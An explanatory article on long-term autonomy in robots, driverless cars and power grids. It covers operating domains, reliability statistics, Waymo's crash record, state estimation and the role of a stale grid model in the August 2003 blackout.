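# Long-term autonomy of robots, vehicles and power grids under uncertainty

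## What long-term autonomy asks of a machine

Long-term autonomy is the ability of a machine or network to operate in the physical world for weeks, months or years with little or no human intervention. Developers of self-driving cars, farm robots, planetary rovers and electricity grids that balance their own supply and demand all aim for it. The hard part is coping with change, since a machine can run for years if nothing around it changes. Over a few months on a real street or field, the seasons turn, lenses get dirty, bearings wear and kerbs get moved. Sooner or later an unexpected event occurs, a situation that the designers did not model and the training data did not cover.

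American research planners were using the umbrella term *intelligent physical systems* for such machines by October 2015, when a defence-funded workshop met on the subject. Koditschek, Kumar and Lee, in *Future Directions of Intelligent Physical Systems*, divided the field into action, reasoning and interaction with people. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, then built a programme around the term, with proposal deadlines from December 2016 to June 2020. The NSF's 2018 call for proposals, *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, describes intelligent physical systems as combining perception, cognition, communication and actuation (the power to move or switch things) to operate in the physical world. Its examples are robots, self-driving vehicles, underwater exploration vehicles and smart grids. A newer label, "physical AI", covers much the same ground. *Physical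 AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies it to artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

The NSF wrote of "extended periods of time" without giving a number. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) set the standard for an indoor service robot at several weeks of continuous operation. The project was a European effort that put mobile robots into offices and care homes.

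The 2018 call sought four aspects in a system:

- **Cognizant:** it tracks its own capabilities and limits, anticipates failures and replans around them.
- **Taskable:** it turns a high-level and possibly vague instruction into a concrete plan that suits the circumstances.
- **Adaptive:** it changes its behaviour over time, drawing on its own experience, on that of other machines or people, and on instruction.
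- **Ethical:** it takes legal and social rules into account when it chooses an action. The NSF's example was a drone that turns off its camera when the lens points into a private home.

The National Science Foundation's 2016 call listed five aspects. The NSF later revised the list, making "knowledge-rich" a precondition for the other aspects and replacing "reflective" with "adaptive". It also moved self-monitoring and fault diagnosis under "cognizant", which also covers a machine's awareness of its limits.

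That shift fits the opening of the 2018 document, where the NSF judged that most intelligent physical systems operated in pre-programmed ways in a narrow range of contexts. They could seldom handle novel situations, or even detect when they were "outside their areas of expertise". The second failing is more dangerous. A car that cannot drive in snow can pull over if it detects the snow, but otherwise it keeps producing steering commands that look exactly like its good ones.

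The NSF also ruled out pre-programmed factory robots, although many of them run for years with hardly any attention. It defines autonomy as working without supervision *in the face of* uncertain, unanticipated and changing situations, which production lines are designed to prevent. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) had already made the same distinction. Automation follows rules that engineers fix in advance, so they can test it against all expected inputs or a representative set of them. An autonomous system has a goal and some constraints, and nobody can write its rules for every case. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) left manufacturing and warehouse logistics out of its survey for a related reason. The owners largely control the surroundings there, so the problem is reduced to keeping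 the hardware and software running.

The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. The NSF listed "factory settings" among its uncertain environments in 2016, then replaced the phrase with "underwater" in 2018. A factory floor where people walk around is still uncertain enough to qualify, because the NSF excluded only pre-programmed robots working inside fences.

### The control loop

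All these systems repeat the same five-step loop. The machine *measures* with cameras, laser scanners, voltage sensors or other instruments. It *estimates* its own current condition and that of its surroundings from these noisy, incomplete measurements, a step engineers call state estimation. It *plans* using a policy, which is a rule or learned model that maps measurements or estimates to actions. It *acts*, for example by turning a wheel or opening a circuit breaker. Then it *checks* whether the result matches what was expected and starts measuring again.

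The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three stages, See, Think and Act, and includes checking in the return from action to observation. Checking is a separate step here because the NSF's diagnosis concerned it. In this step, the machine checks whether its last action worked and whether it is still in conditions it can handle.

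In practice the steps do not take turns. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a small drone:

- The map of the surroundings updates about 2 times a second.
- The planner produces a new trajectory about 10 times a second.
- Object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second.
- The flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second.

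At those rates the controller makes a hundred corrections for every new map. Each part uses the latest output from the others, however old it is, so if the mapping program stalls, the drone keeps flying smoothly on stale information. Newer designs replace several steps with one learned model that goes straight from camera images to motion. Gammelli and colleagues hold that such a model still performs the same functions, because a robot must do some perceiving, deciding and acting to work at all. But merging the steps makes it harder to find the one that went wrong.

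### The operating domain

An operating domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and loads, for which engineers designed and tested a system. The car industry usually calls it the *operational design domain*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 4 car does so only inside its domain, which might be one city in dry weather. A Level 5 car would drive on any road and in any conditions a human driver could manage.

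Regulators now use the concept. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

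Machines that work off the road need a longer list of operating conditions. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, point out that a farm machine drives in order to do other work, which sets its own demands on speed, path and timing. The description should therefore include soil, crop type, growth stage and the work process itself. Researchers on autonomous ships use an "operational envelope" that also includes the capabilities of the human operators, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes. By that definition, a ship can leave its envelope because the crew on shore is too small.

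A written domain also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. Felske and colleagues describe a draft industry format, ASAM OpenODD, with a restrictive mode that places anything unlisted outside the domain and a permissive mode that places it inside. If nobody thought to list hail, the restrictive mode requires the machine to stop in a hailstorm, while the permissive mode lets it continue untested. The choice hardly matters over a single afternoon, but over a year the restrictive machine stops often and the permissive one operates in a growing number of conditions that its makers never examined.

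No list of limits can cover every situation, though. A mattress on a dry, sunlit motorway can be an unexpected event even when the weather, road and speed are all within limits. A machine can also leave its domain gradually, with no obvious boundary, as when a field grows steadily wetter. NATO's standard for ground-vehicle mobility, which Felske and colleagues review, deals with this by replacing the fixed limit with the probability that a given vehicle will get across given terrain.

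### Cars, grids and field robots

The loop and the domain are common to robots, vehicles and power grids, but the time available, the meaning of "stop" and the people involved differ greatly.

| | Self-driving car | Power grid | Field robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast it must decide** | Fractions of a second to brake or steer | About a tenth of a second to isolate a short circuit; seconds to correct frequency; minutes to a day to schedule generators | Fractions of a second to avoid an obstacle; minutes or hours to change the work plan |
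| **What a safe stop looks like** | Standing still away from traffic; stopping in the lane is a poor second | None for the whole grid: it cuts off the faulty part, or some customers, and keeps the rest supplied | Usually standing still with tools off; a drone must land first |
| **Who the human in charge is** | The person in the driver's seat at Level 3; at Level 4, often company staff at a distance | Control-room operators, on duty day and night | A farmer, site supervisor or safety operator, sometimes far away |
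| **How often conditions change** | Every second with traffic; hourly with weather and light; over months with roadworks | Constantly with demand, wind and sun; over years as equipment ages | Slowly from minute to minute; heavily over days and seasons |

Kunze and colleagues rated application areas on similar lines, scoring roads high for dynamics (how much moves while the machine is working) and medium for variability of the environment. They scored field settings such as farms, forests and mines medium for dynamics and high for variability. A car must therefore react quickly in a fairly regular environment, while a field robot has more time to decide but may find that its surroundings have changed greatly since last month.

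Of the rows in the table, the one on stopping matters most. Under SAE International's levels of driving automation, the person in the driver's seat takes over after a failure at Level 3, whereas a Level 4 system must itself reach a *minimal risk condition*, such as a parked position. Stopping removes most of the danger for a car or a tractor, but it also ends the autonomous run until the machine recovers or somebody helps it. A power grid cannot stop safely, because hospitals and water pumps depend on it and the blackout would itself be the accident.

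### Measuring it

Most measures of long-term autonomy count interventions or failures against time or distance. An intervention is any action a person had to take to keep the system running or safe.

**Mean time between failures** is total operating time divided by the number of failures. Its companion, mean time to repair, gives the average time needed to restore service, and the two together yield availability, the share of time in which the system can work:

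availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A robot that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes 25 hours to repair, on average, is available 80% of the time. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends computing both averages from maintenance logs, along with autonomous hours and the number of remote resets. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. Even with M at 1,000 hours, the chance of running for a 30-day month (720 hours) without a failure is only about 49%. Worn parts and winter weather violate the constant-rate assumption, usually by making failures more frequent.

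**Interventions per hour or per mile** measure how much a machine depends on people. Some researchers quote the reciprocals, mean time and mean distance between interventions. The share of autonomous operation depends on whether it is measured by distance or time. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), walking robots surveying woodland moved autonomously for over 80% of the distance, or 90% of the mission time. Most interventions lasted under 20 seconds or covered less than 5 metres. A percentage doesn't show how many interventions there were or how serious they were. Kunze and colleagues cite a car of the mid-1990s that steered itself for 98.2% of 6,000 miles, leaving the driver to steer roughly 108 miles.

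Each test of autonomy needs to state what it counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot motion, in runs that typically lasted an hour. It counted an intervention whenever an operator aborted the run or the robot exceeded the time limit for a task. Without the time limit, a robot that got stuck would have had no interventions recorded if the operator left it alone.

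**Total system lifetime**, a measure from Hawes and colleagues, is how long a system stays available for autonomous operation. It resets to zero after an unrecoverable failure or an expert intervention that the robot did not request. It does not reset when the robot gets help that a person on site can easily give, such as a push it requests from a passer-by.

**Autonomy percentage**, from the same researchers, is the time a system spends actively performing tasks divided by the time it is allowed to operate autonomously. For their robots, the allowed time was usually office hours.

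Hawes and colleagues added the percentage because a system that does nothing can easily achieve a long lifetime. A robot left on its charger for a year has a lifetime of a year, with no failures or interventions. Lifetime can also mislead in real use. Two of their 2014 deployments each had a total lifetime of about 21 days, but one robot was busy for 39% of its permitted time and the other for 18%. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that one robot was better, but the lifetime figures alone would not have shown it.

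The same trap catches measures of human effort. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a field campaign with a mixed team of robots, people had to drive the robots by hand, unplanned, for only 8.45% of mission time. Downtime, however, came to 52%; one robot sat inactive for 31.8% of the mission after technical problems at the start. A robot that is not running needs no driver. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), written for lunar and planetary field tests, offers one remedy, a ratio called robot attention demand:

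attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + time the robot stays productive without input)

If an operator spends 2 minutes helping and the robot then works alone for 18, the demand on the operator's time is 0.1. Idle hours do not lower the demand, because only productive time counts.

Autonomy percentage also has a weakness, since a slow robot scores higher by spending longer on each task. Hawes and colleagues acknowledged that neither of their measures captures the quality of the service. Power companies measure the quality of their service by how it affects customers, for example by the average number of minutes a year that a customer goes without electricity. This suits a grid better than counting interventions, because grid operators intervene routinely throughout the day.

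## Why rare events make reliability hard to reach and hard to prove

A success rate that looks excellent over an afternoon can make a month of unattended work almost impossible. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 steps a day, such as grasping an object, passing through a doorway or turning at the end of a crop row, and gets 99.9% of them right. It fails about once a day. The chance of a day without a failure is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, and the chance of 30 days in a row without one is about one in ten trillion.

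For a robot to have a 90% chance of running 30 days, or 30,000 steps, without a failure, its failure rate per step *f* must satisfy (1 − *f*)^30,000 = 0.9. That gives *f* ≈ 0.105 ÷ 30,000, or about 3.5 failures per million steps, which is about 285 times lower than the failure rate of the robot that got 99.9% of its steps right. A 90% chance of running a year without a failure requires a rate of about 0.29 failures per million steps.

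Each step also depends on several modules in series, meaning that the step succeeds only if every module does its part. If the modules fail independently, their reliabilities multiply:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If each of the five stages of the control loop has a module that is 99.9% reliable, the whole loop is only 0.999^5, or 99.5%, reliable, and the robot fails five times a day instead of once. Failure rates this small nearly add up, so a budget of 3.5 failures per million steps allows each module about 0.7. Even if four modules were perfect, a fifth at 99.9% would still fail 1,000 times per million steps, far over the budget.

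Real modules are not independent, so multiplying their separately measured reliabilities can overestimate or underestimate the reliability of the whole chain. A planner tested on perfect maps will do worse on merely acceptable ones, so the product tends to be too high. If one cause makes several modules fail on the same step, however, the failures overlap and the chain does slightly better than the product. Shared causes have the opposite and much larger effect on backups. Two cameras that each go blind once in 1,000 steps will both be blind once in a million steps if their failures are unrelated, but as often as once in 1,000 if low sun blinds both at once.

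Retrying is the easiest way to reach this level of reliability. A robot that retries every failed grasp, with the same 99.9% chance of success, fails twice in a row only once in a million steps, well within the limit of 3.5 failures per million. To stay within that limit, it must detect about 99.75% of its failures, and the second attempt must be independent of the first. This isn't the case if, for example, the gripper has a torn pad that makes both attempts fail.

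### Proving a low failure rate

If the robot completes a month of *n* steps without a failure, we can calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate *p*. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* steps is (1 − *p*)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the upper limit at 95% confidence. They call this the rule of three.

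For the clean month, the rule gives 3 ÷ 30,000, so the trial shows only that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 steps. A robot that failed at exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of completing the month without a failure. To show a rate of 3.5 per million, the robot would need about 850,000 steps without a failure, which is 2.3 years of work. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 1.35 million steps.

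Developers can shorten a 28-month test to one month by running 28 robots at once. This assumes that a month on 28 robots is equivalent to 28 months on one, which holds for dropped objects but not for worn bearings, because each robot runs for only a month.

Operating experience is harder to pool across power grids than across fleets of similar vehicles. If a region has gone 30 years without a general blackout, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that such blackouts occur there less than once every ten years on average. For most of those 30 years, the grid also had different power stations and loads from today's.

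### The RAND calculation

Cars have the best statistics of any autonomous machine, because many near-identical vehicles cover long distances and the law requires people to report serious crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculated how far even cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads in 2013. For a test without failures they used the formula C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence, R the reliability per mile and n the number of miles. At 95% confidence this is the exact form of the rule of three, and it gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

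That is the easiest case, since it assumes no deaths and shows only that the cars are no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fatality rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They found that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars, to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

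More common events require far fewer test miles. To show that a car matches the human rate, developers would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. A large improvement also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. Developers can therefore show that a much safer car crashes less often long before they can show that it kills fewer people, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety on fatalities by test-driving before release. They recommended adding simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

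### The record of driverless cars by 2026

Ten years later, Waymo has driven far enough to test part of this. The company began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs Level 4 taxis without a driver in several American cities. The most careful outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash reports that operators had to file with the federal road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024 with police records of human crashes for the calendar years 2021 to 2024.

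Most of the work was in counting the crashes fairly. Operators had to report contacts as slight as a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave over half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 incidents that happened on public roads with the automation switched on. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years, excluding motorways, where the driverless Waymos did not go.

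| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The overall result is solid, with a ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate of 0.32 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The Austin figure is almost uninformative, because two crashes in roughly half a million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Small counts also make the estimates for individual crash types uncertain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that estimate rests on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human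 rate to more than three times it.

The study has limits that more miles would not remove. Whether a reasonable person would have called the police is a matter of judgement, though the researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to correct for that. About half of the crashed Waymos were also empty, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of empty cars. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

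The evidence also concerns a single company. Jang found that Waymo accounted for 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the operator had listed no driver of any kind. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates, as IIHS noted in its announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo's own latest figures, announced on 24 September 2026, cover five times the distance. Its safety page gives 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports that, compared with human drivers on similar streets, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The airbag figure helps to answer the point about empty cars, since a Waymo's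 airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

The two analyses found effects in the same direction but of different sizes, mostly because they used different crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put human drivers around San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and raises it to account for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues used a wider area and did not adjust the police counts. Each choice is defensible, but the fivefold gap between the baselines is a reason to treat any single percentage for the city with caution.

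### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo has now driven about 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case. At most, that distance would show that the cars' fatality rate is no worse than the 2013 national average, and only if no one had died. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but by a rough estimate a driver with the average human rate would have had only 1.1 on average over that distance, and a one-in-three chance of none. Over 271 million miles, that driver would have about six on average.

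Waymo's percentage for crashes causing serious injury or death implies about three such crashes, where its benchmark predicts 58. At most about three crashes can therefore have been fatal, not counting any for which Waymo could not obtain the police report. If none were fatal, the record would be strong evidence that the cars kill less often than human drivers do. Three fatal crashes would not settle the question, because cars that killed as often as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

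Waymo also relies on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the crashes people cause, but the method leaves out any kind of crash that only a machine would cause.

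Every rate in the record covers many releases of Waymo's software, which the company pools because splitting the 271 million miles by release would leave too few for each. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. If a release lasts that long, it gathers about as much evidence as the whole IIHS study before the next one replaces it, which is far too little to estimate its death rate.

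### Why a good average says little about the unfamiliar

An overall crash rate is the average of the crash rates in each kind of situation, weighted by each situation's share of the miles. A rare situation therefore barely affects the overall rate, however badly the car handles it. If a situation comes up once in ten million miles and the car crashes every time, it adds 0.1 to Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles. That change is well inside the margin of error, so the overall rate would not reveal the flaw.

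A situation that has never occurred has no weight in a safety record. According to Waymo's safety page, the cities in its analysis get no appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark measures driving in snow. In July 2026 the company announced that it was preparing driverless operation in Denver, which has snowy winters. Almost none of its 271 million miles are relevant to how its cars will handle an icy Denver junction, though all of them are relevant to the same junction in June.

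Crash rates also leave out bad driving that doesn't end in a collision. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) presents the company's figures alongside local reports of its cars driving past stopped school buses, into an active crime scene and into floodwater. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't raise the crash rate, but it would worry a regulator. Because every car in the fleet runs the same software, they all share any such flaw, whereas one human driver's carelessness is little evidence of how the next will drive.

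Some evidence from new surroundings favours Waymo. Its cars covered 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, a city new to its analysis in 2026, with 87% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues note that their 68% is in line with the 64% and 55% found in earlier studies, and take this as a sign that the company has kept its level of safety while its domain grew. They still warn that the results may not hold in future locations. Atlanta resembled the older cities in the ways that matter most to the car, since it is warm and the cars drove on surface streets there as they had elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raised a further limit, that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

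### Why no system is independent of its setting

A working system always relies on some assumptions, such as that it will have a map, operate in warm weather or drive only on surface streets. Engineers would like to build a *domain-independent* machine, one that works equally well anywhere, but there is an old argument in artificial intelligence that they can't remove every assumption.

In the late 1970s John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, tried to state in logic the conditions under which an action succeeds. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars that are unbroken and fit the rowlocks. Even after adding so many conditions that the rule is too cumbersome to use, anyone can still think of another that is missing. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

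Ordinary driving maneuvers can fail in rare situations that engineers did not fully anticipate. In 2024 Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars drove into a utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The map led the car to treat the spot as a place to stop, and the software gave poles a low damage score. Pulling over where the map shows room had worked on many streets, but it is safe only if no pole stands in the space, and the engineers had not made that condition strong enough. They could strengthen it afterwards, but nobody could have given them a complete list of such conditions beforehand.

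McCarthy's remedy was a form of default reasoning. The machine assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it has evidence to the contrary, so it can act without checking endless conditions. People do roughly the same. But the method depends on the machine being able to detect what is abnormal. A car that cannot detect flooding will go on assuming that the road ahead is dry.

A system's reliability depends on where it operates. An action succeeds only under certain conditions, and no finite list contains them all, so every system takes some for granted. Those assumptions will hold in some places and fail in others. A figure such as 99.9% therefore applies to a machine in a particular setting, and it can change when either does. Makers can replace an assumption with a measurement, as when a car reads lane markings with its cameras instead of relying on a map, but the measurement has conditions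 of its own, such as visible paint.

A licensed driver can rent a car in a foreign city and drive it without a map of the kerbs. But people have domains too, and a driver from a warm climate can struggle in a first snowfall. Some assumptions, such as that solid things stay solid, hold practically everywhere, and a system that relied only on those would be general enough for any purpose. McCarthy's argument doesn't rule out such a system, but the safe assumptions are also the weak ones. A car that assumed only solid objects and gravity would have to creep, because it couldn't count on oncoming traffic keeping to its side of the road. Engineers keep strong assumptions because they make systems faster and cheaper. General-purpose robot policies, which are single models trained on many tasks and machines, widen the range of settings, but they also move the assumptions out of the program, where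 an engineer can read them, and into the training data.

Rare events remain a problem for every car on sale or in service. IIHS noted in July 2026 that Level 5 vehicles, which could drive in all conditions, do not yet exist.

### Does more data shorten the list of surprises?

An engineer may accept this and still reply that the list doesn't have to be complete, because a fleet that drives long enough will meet nearly everything that matters, and its makers can fix each problem once for every car. Waymo makes a similar argument. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company says that at that scale, pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights are regular events.

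The reply is right for hazards like those, and the crash figures support it. Its weakness is that there may be a great many kinds of rare event. By the rule of three, any one kind that has not occurred in 271 million miles probably occurs less than about once in 90 million miles, but that limit applies to each kind separately.

In an invented example, a fleet faces 1,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once in a billion miles, so it meets a surprise about once every million miles. After 271 million miles it would have met about 240 of the kinds and missed about 760. Even if engineers had perfectly fixed every kind the fleet had met, the rate of new surprises would have fallen by only a quarter. If there were instead 20 kinds, each 50 times as common, the fleet would have met practically all of them over the same distance, and engineers could have fixed them. The benefit of fixing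 observed surprises therefore depends on how the rare events are distributed, which engineers can estimate only from the events the fleet has already met. If many kinds have turned up exactly once, many more probably remain unseen.

A growing fleet also meets new kinds of surprise more often. In the example, Waymo's first 50 million miles, which took until the end of 2024, would have revealed about 49 new kinds of surprise, or roughly three every three months. The 50 million miles it drove between April and June 2026 would have revealed about 39. The company would have dealt with thirteen times as many new kinds per month as before, even though its cars would have become safer per mile.

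Data also helps only with the situations it covers. More driving in Phoenix will not add examples of black ice. When a machine gets through a situation by luck, or fails without detecting it, it records nothing that would prompt its makers to fix the problem. Meanwhile, new situations keep appearing, such as new kinds of vehicle, new road layouts and crops bred to a different height.

Proving reliability from operating hours is much harder for field robots than for cars, because field robots accumulate far fewer hours. Ten forestry robots that each work 1,000 hours a year collect 10,000 hours in total. If none of them has a serious accident in that year, the rule of three gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about one accident per 3,300 hours, or three a year for the fleet.

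## Estimating the state of a changing world

Every decision in the control loop starts from an estimate, because no instrument gives a car its exact position on the road or shows the condition of a whole power grid. Software has to infer both, and it does this in much the same way for robots and grids. It predicts what the sensors should read, compares that with the actual readings, and uses the difference to correct its estimate.

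### Predict and correct

NASA flew Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms, on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Its motion sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and software added these up over time to predict the craft's position, velocity and attitude (its tilt and heading). Measurement errors also add up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration makes the position wrong by ½ × 0.01 × t², or half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

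To correct this drift, a downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the software used each picture's timestamp to calculate where rocks and sand ripples from earlier pictures should now appear. It then corrected its estimates using the differences between the calculated and actual positions.

The size of the correction depends on the accuracy of the prediction and of the measurement. The standard rule, the Kalman filter, expresses accuracy as a variance, the average squared error. Suppose a robot's prediction puts it 10 metres along a corridor with a variance of 4, and a laser measurement puts it at 12 metres with a variance of 1. The filter closes this fraction of the gap:

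K = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new estimate is 11.6 metres, and its variance is (1 − K) × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than that of either source alone. Ingenuity's filter applied a version of this rule to many quantities at once, including the errors of the helicopter's motion sensors, according to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024).

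The filter calculates its reported accuracy from the variances that engineers entered, which can become wrong over long operation. Suppose dust and age raise the laser's real variance from 1 to 9 while the setting stays at 1. The filter still reports a variance of 0.8, but the real one is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 9, or about 5.9. The robot would now do better to ignore the laser and rely on its prediction, which has a variance of 4. Software can detect the ageing sensor by tracking the gaps between prediction and measurement, which are now typically 3.6 metres instead of the 2.2 metres that the settings imply.

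### Estimating the state of a grid

Grid operators need the condition of an entire network at one moment. Remote units at power stations and substations report switch positions, voltages and power flows every few seconds or minutes, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes. The unknown state, x, is the voltage at every junction: its strength, and how far its alternating cycle runs ahead of or behind the others. Given x and a list of which lines are connected, the laws of circuits fix the power flow on every line. Engineers write the readings they would expect from a given state as h(x) and the actual readings as z. The estimator then looks for the state that makes this sum as small as possible:

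J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ÷ σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the typical error of meter i, so precise meters count for more. Engineers call this method *weighted least squares*, and the Kalman rule is a special case of it. If we enter the corridor robot's prediction and its laser reading as two measurements, J is again smallest at 11.6 metres. A grid's equations cannot be solved directly, so the software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Sometimes the guesses never converge, and the operator gets no estimate.

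Grids usually have more meters than unknowns, so operators can check the readings for bad data. Suppose two lines bring power into a substation and one takes it out. The meters read 100 and 60 megawatts coming in and 190 going out, each with a typical error of 2. The best fit is 110 and 70 in and 180 out, which leaves every reading off by 10. Dividing each of these differences by the typical error, squaring the results and adding them gives J = 75. If the meters were working properly, J would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so something is wrong. But all three readings are off by the same amount, so the test cannot identify the faulty one.

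A second meter on the outgoing line reads 161 megawatts, which lets engineers identify the faulty reading. With this meter included, the best fit differs from the reading of 190 by 17.6 megawatts, far more than from any other reading. They divide each difference by the size they would expect from a working meter, discard the reading with the largest result, and run the estimate again. The remaining three readings agree to within a megawatt.

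A large J shows that the readings and the model disagree, but not which is wrong. If a line has disconnected and the model still lists it as connected, h(x) is wrong and every meter may be right, so discarding readings would throw away good data.

### The blackout of August 2003

An out-of-date list of power lines contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off electricity to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Some areas had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the blackout began in Ohio, where two organisations lost track of the grid's state that afternoon.

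One was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes and fed a *contingency analysis*, which simulated whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. The model still showed a line in service after it had gone out, because nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated its status. An analyst corrected the entry and had a good solution by 13:00. The analyst had switched off the five-minute trigger to investigate the problem, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

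Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed to solve because the model still had another line, Stuart–Atlanta, in service. That line had hit a tree and disconnected at 14:02. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly confirmed that it was in service. A call to the neighbouring grid operator twenty minutes later corrected the mistake, and the tools were back in automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascading failure began. According to the investigators' simulations, the loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on the grid around Cleveland, so it mattered only because the wrong entry stopped the estimator.

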